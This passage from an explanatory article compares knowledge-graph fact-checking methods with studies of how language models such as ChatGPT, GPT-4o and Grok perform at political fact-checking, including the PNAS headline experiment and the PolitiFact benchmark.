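The 2015 method has very different scores in the 2016 and 2017 papers, although both tested it on nearly the same statements, which Shi and Weninger had shared with the Indiana group. Its AUROC on chief executives is 0.614 in the 2016 paper and 0.898 in the 2017 paper. On bestsellers, it is 0.641 and 0.950, respectively.

Shi and Weninger limited the 2015 method to paths of length 3, whereas the Indiana group let it search for the best path of any length. This difference may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Both papers limited the Katz measure to paths of length 3, and its AUROC still rose from 0.600 to 0.875 on chief executives and from 0.623 to 0.965 on bestsellers.

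A more likely explanation is the deletion of edges. Shi and Weninger removed every edge with the predicate under test, so their graph contained no "author" edges when they tested bestsellers. The Indiana group kept the "author" edges of other books, because a path in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* from *David and Goliath* through *What the Dog Saw* to Gladwell needs one. Similarly, some of the paper's paths from a company to its chief executive run through a subsidiary and end with a "keyPerson" edge, which Shi and Weninger would have deleted.

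If this inference is right, the two papers tested different situations. Shi and Weninger's test resembles checking a kind of fact that the graph doesn't contain. The Indiana group's test is closer to checking a fact that is missing from one infobox when other infoboxes contain similar facts. That case is easier and probably more common for a tool based on Wikipedia.

The age of the graph may also have mattered. Shi and Weninger used DBpedia data from April 2014, but their bestseller lists ran until 2015. The Indiana group used a release from April 2016, which left time for facts about the newer books to be added. The evaluation procedure probably made little difference. Shi and Weninger passed the scores through a logistic regression with ten-fold cross-validation, but a regression on a single score should hardly change the order of the statements, which determines the AUROC.

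### What the repairs leave unsolved

All of these methods need a triple whose subject and object are already nodes in the graph. The Indiana group's 2017 graph still has no dates or numbers. A claim that one event caused another, or that a politician broke a promise, is hard to express as a single triple.

Facts also change. Shi and Weninger point out that "Rome is the capital of the Roman Empire" was true only until the capital moved to Constantinople. The Indiana group's examples include a path linking Twitter to Dick Costolo as its chief executive, but Costolo left that job in July 2015, months before the date of the graph. Some knowledge graphs, such as Wikidata, record when and where a fact holds. The group suggested steering the search towards facts from the right period, but left this for future work.

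Errors in the graph are a more serious problem for the 2015 method than its average results suggest. A direct edge always scores 1, so a single false entry in an infobox gives a false statement the highest possible score. Fusion noted that hoaxes get past Wikipedia's editors, particularly on obscure subjects.

One way to deal with gaps in a graph is to consult texts as well, or instead. Bouadjenek, Zobel and Verspoor (2019), in *Automated assessment of biological database assertions using the scientific literature*, checked claims about genes, proteins and diseases against about 1.13 million research articles. They found that many pairs with no known relation still appear together in articles, a problem similar to the one with paths in a graph. Their program therefore also counts words that suggest a particular relation, such as "mutation", in sentences that mention both entities.

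The program classified 89% of gene–disease claims correctly and 79% of claims about interactions between proteins. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 50% and 62% of the time. The gene–disease pairs appeared together in an average of 142 articles, compared with 14 for the protein pairs, and Bouadjenek and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in accuracy. Text can fill some of the gaps in a graph, but it also offers the least information on subjects that few people have written about.

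More recent work combines graphs with language models, which removes the need for a person to write a triple. *Semantic knowledge graph fusion for fake news detection* (Dar, Hashmy and colleagues, 2025) classifies whole social media posts about COVID-19 as real or fake. DistilBERT, a small language model, turns the text of a post into numbers that represent its content. A model based on BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, finds the medical entities in the post. Another program represents those entities as numbers derived from their place in a COVID-19 knowledge graph. The system combines all this information to label the post.

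Dar and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on a standard set of COVID-19 posts. However, the label depends on the wording of a post as well as on the graph, so a correct label doesn't show that the graph confirmed or contradicted the claim. The numerical representation also gives journalists no path to inspect. The researchers extended the graph by using software to extract relations from the abstracts and introductions of research papers, some of them preprints, so mistakes by the software or in the papers can become edges. Dar and colleagues list unreliable data, limited coverage and the changing nature of fake news as unsolved problems for methods that rely on stored knowledge.

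## Menczer's studies of fact-checking by language models, 2023 to 2026

The 2015 method required somebody to turn each claim into a triple. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and generate more of it, removed that requirement. A chatbot user can paste in a claim as ordinary text, even one with dates or negations, and get a verdict with reasons. The generated reasons can sound sensible and still be wrong, and they are harder to check than a path through a knowledge graph, where a journalist can look up each edge.

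One remedy is to make the model search for evidence and show it. In *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) had models write search queries, read the results, reach a verdict and cite their sources. The models did better with the search results than without them.

Menczer co-authored two studies of fact-checking by language models. Matthew DeVerna led both, working with Harry Yaojun Yan and Kai-Cheng Yang. One tested whether a chatbot's fact-checks help people tell true headlines from false ones, and the other compared the verdicts of 15 models with those of professional fact-checkers.

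### An experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues reported their first results in an August 2023 preprint, *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*. The study appeared in the journal PNAS in December 2024 under a more cautious title, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. The change was sensible, since the study covered 40 headlines and one model, a January 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. DeVerna called the model "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*.

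The 40 headlines came from real stories about US politics. Half were true, and half favoured each party. The researchers asked ChatGPT once whether each headline was likely to be true. It rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three (15%), called four false (20%) and was unsure about 13 (65%). DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the true stories may have been too recent for the model to have seen them in training.

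The experiment had 2,159 US participants. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. In the "forced" condition, ChatGPT's answer appeared under every headline, and in the "optional" condition, participants could click a button to see it. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people.

The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe (or would share) minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 30 percentage points. The table shows the difference from the control group, in percentage points.

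| Condition | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, forced | −4.50 | −0.43 |
| ChatGPT, optional | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| Human fact-checks | +18.06 | +8.98 |

None of the four differences for ChatGPT is statistically significant. For belief in the forced condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from −10.04 to +0.90. That interval is compatible with a fairly large harm but at most a small benefit.

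The figures for human fact-checks are less reliable than they appear. In March 2023, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the control group and the two ChatGPT conditions. They added the human fact-checks because reviewers asked for them, and collected those data between March and June 2024 without a new control group. The gain of 18 points therefore comes from comparing people recruited a year apart. In the sharing group, 60% of the people who saw human fact-checks failed an attention check, compared with 50% of the control group, and the researchers excluded everyone who failed.

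DeVerna and colleagues then split the headlines by ChatGPT's answer, again comparing the forced condition with the control group. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines for which its answer was uncertain rose by 9.12 points. Willingness to share true headlines that it had labeled true rose by 11.09 points. These comparisons are still between randomly assigned groups, but each rests on very few headlines, with only two behind the 9.12-point rise.

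The results for people who chose to see ChatGPT's answers are much larger and much harder to interpret. In the optional condition, participants who clicked the button were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly rejected than participants who didn't click. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind. It is more likely that people clicked on headlines they already found plausible or interesting than that being told a headline was false made them believe it. The forced condition supports this explanation, because the same correct answers didn't significantly raise belief in false headlines there.

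### Errors, or being an AI?

Most of the gain from human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people believed 15.63 points more often, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so its fact-checks had little chance to produce a similar gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people ignore a fact-check because an AI wrote it.

If ChatGPT's three confirmations had each been as persuasive as a human fact-check, they would have raised average belief in the 20 true headlines by roughly 3/20 of 15.63 points, or 2.3 points. Wrongly calling four of the headlines false would have lowered the average by about 4/20 of 12.75 points, or 2.6 points. Even with that persuasiveness, ChatGPT would have had almost no net effect on belief in true headlines, assuming that its unsure answers made no difference.

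The fact-checks differed in other ways too. The human ones were always correct, opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT's were often vague. Participants knew when ChatGPT had written the text, but nobody told the other group that people had written theirs. To isolate the effect of the AI label, researchers would have to show the same text under different labels, which DeVerna and colleagues suggest for future work. The label could well matter, since *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports such scepticism even about true headlines, though its findings are about headlines rather than fact-checks.

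Newer experiments suggest that people do respond to an AI's verdicts. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss the headlines with a chatbot, and rate their trust again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search and were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. Trust rose by about one point on average when a chatbot correctly called a headline true, and fell by about as much when it wrongly called a true headline false.

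The researchers gave the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant, which made surprisingly little difference. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in trust may come from asking people the same question again.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) also found that fact-checks by language models shifted beliefs, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The effects were about as large as those in studies of professional fact-checking. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, their responses split along party lines. This didn't happen with Perplexity, a rival chatbot. Labeling the source can therefore affect how people respond, but the newer results suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes and vagueness more likely explain its poor results in the PNAS experiment.

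### Fifteen models and PolitiFact

The second study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured how often 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek agreed with professional fact-checkers. It used claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, by which time the models were old. The dates in OpenAI's model names run from July 2024 to March 2025, and the Google models belong to the Gemini 2.0 generation.

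Each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it didn't have enough information. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, which gives each label equal weight. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall R is the share of claims with that label that the model labels correctly.

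Models given only the claim and the name of whoever made it did very badly. The standard models, without special reasoning or search features, scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Picking labels at random would score about 0.16, given how often each label occurs in the sample.

The measure is harsh because calling a "False" claim "Mostly false" counts against a model as much as calling it "True". The line between "False" and "Pants on Fire" depends on whether a claim is ridiculous as well as inaccurate. In a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo, which DeVerna and colleagues cite, the much older GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims with only two labels, true and false.

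The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, written by GPT-3.5. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies a model with retrieved documents to use in its answer. For each claim, a program converted the text into numbers, found the summaries with the most similar numbers, and added three, six or nine of them to the prompt. The table gives macro F1 for eight of the configurations.

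| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1, with reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini, with search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, with search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained only 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but it didn't help Gemini. With search on and no summaries, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in just 14 of its 6,137 answers.

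In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had checked the claim. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the GPT models tended to cite sources that Democrats share more than Republicans do, though nearly 99% of the sources had a good reliability rating.

Summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average, a figure that is so high mainly because the starting scores were so low. DeepSeek-V3 gained 258%, rising from 0.25 to 0.89. GPT-4o with search gained 21% from summaries and reached 0.92, the best result in the study, compared with 0.90 for the best standard model. It probably made most of its remaining errors in choosing between "False" and "Pants on Fire". It found only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, and 15% of the claims it labelled "False" belonged under another label.

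### Hidden and supplied answers

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the summary of the article about the claim itself was among the top three 96% of the time. A model could therefore do well by finding that summary and copying its verdict.

In the 2015 tests, the researchers deleted the edges for the true statements, so they measured inference from related facts. The tests with curated summaries mainly measured retrieval and the use of an existing fact-check. Comparing the AUROC of 95% on world capitals with the macro F1 of 0.90 on PolitiFact claims therefore wouldn't show which approach is better, even if the metrics were the same.

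Removing the matching summary and leaving those of related claims would have made the two studies more alike. Even then, PolitiFact's article might have been in a model's training data, or the model might have found it on the web if it could search. Testing claims newer than the training data would avoid the first problem. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claims they used were older than the tests and that models might do worse on breaking news.

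They conclude that language models are limited by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", rather than by how they reason. The experiment supports the point about access but is weak evidence about reasoning, since a prompt that contains the verdict leaves little to reason about. The researchers report no results for a program that simply copied the verdict of the top-ranked summary, which would have been a useful baseline. It would have got at least half of the labels right, because the matching summary ranked first for at least half of the claims.

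Still, finding and using an existing fact-check is a useful skill, because false claims often come back after somebody has debunked them. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38, so the task isn't trivial for every model. The greater worry is that models often gave a verdict when the database had no matching article, even though the researchers had told them to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant. They also sometimes withheld a verdict when the right summary was there. A fact-checking service built this way could be very reliable on claims that had already been checked, but give no warning when a claim was new.

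### Newer models and chatbots on X

Results from 2026 are better, though the tests differ too much to show how far the models have improved. The chatbots tested by He and colleagues were right at least 80% of the time, but they only had to choose between true, false and unverifiable, and were instructed to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini on 2,159 PolitiFact claims, grouped as true or false. The model's macro F1 was 0.698, compared with about 0.48 for calling every claim false. It correctly classified 92% of the false claims but only 52% of the true ones. ChatGPT 3.5 had the same weakness in 2023, when it confirmed three of 20 true headlines.

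This weakness matters because people often ask about true claims. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests that X users made to Grok in January and February 2026, such as "is this true?". Of the posts that Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. That figure depends on Grok's verdicts, but when the researchers gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" ones.

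A database of professional fact-checks would probably help less with such requests, because fact-checkers concentrate on dubious claims. PolitiFact had rated only a quarter of the 6,137 claims in DeVerna and colleagues' sample "True" or "Mostly true".

Many of Grok's answers also give users little to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Even so, Grok gave about thirty answers for every questioned post that displayed a note from Community Notes, X's own fact-checking system, in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's.

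Professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another, so Grok's measured accuracy depends on whose ratings it is compared with. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time on a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite revised figures for 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (59.3%).

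The same figures make it unlikely that a model judging claims independently would agree with PolitiFact's six labels 86% of the time, as GPT-4o did with summaries. GPT-4o's score much more likely reflects how well it used verdicts that PolitiFact had already reached.

### How far the 2015 paper is a precursor

Menczer co-authored the 2015 paper and both language-model studies. All three address the same problem, which is that human fact-checkers can't keep up with what appears online. Both the 2015 method and the curated summaries depend on knowledge that Wikipedia's editors or PolitiFact's journalists have already checked.

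The curated system has almost no techniques in common with the 2015 method. It compares whole texts by similarity and uses a language model to produce the verdict, whereas the 2015 method looked for paths in a knowledge graph and penalised general entities. The curated system derives from retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. DeVerna and colleagues cited that work in their ChatGPT study when they proposed giving models trusted data, and they did so in the PolitiFact study.

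The August 2024 preprint of the ChatGPT study cites the 2015 paper once, in a group of six references on automated fact-checking. The 2025 preprint of the PolitiFact study doesn't cite the 2015 paper. Its short history of the field mentions ClaimBuster, the University of Texas project, but no method based on a knowledge graph. Its reference list does include a 2024 article on language models and fact-checking that Ciampaglia co-wrote with Menczer and others.
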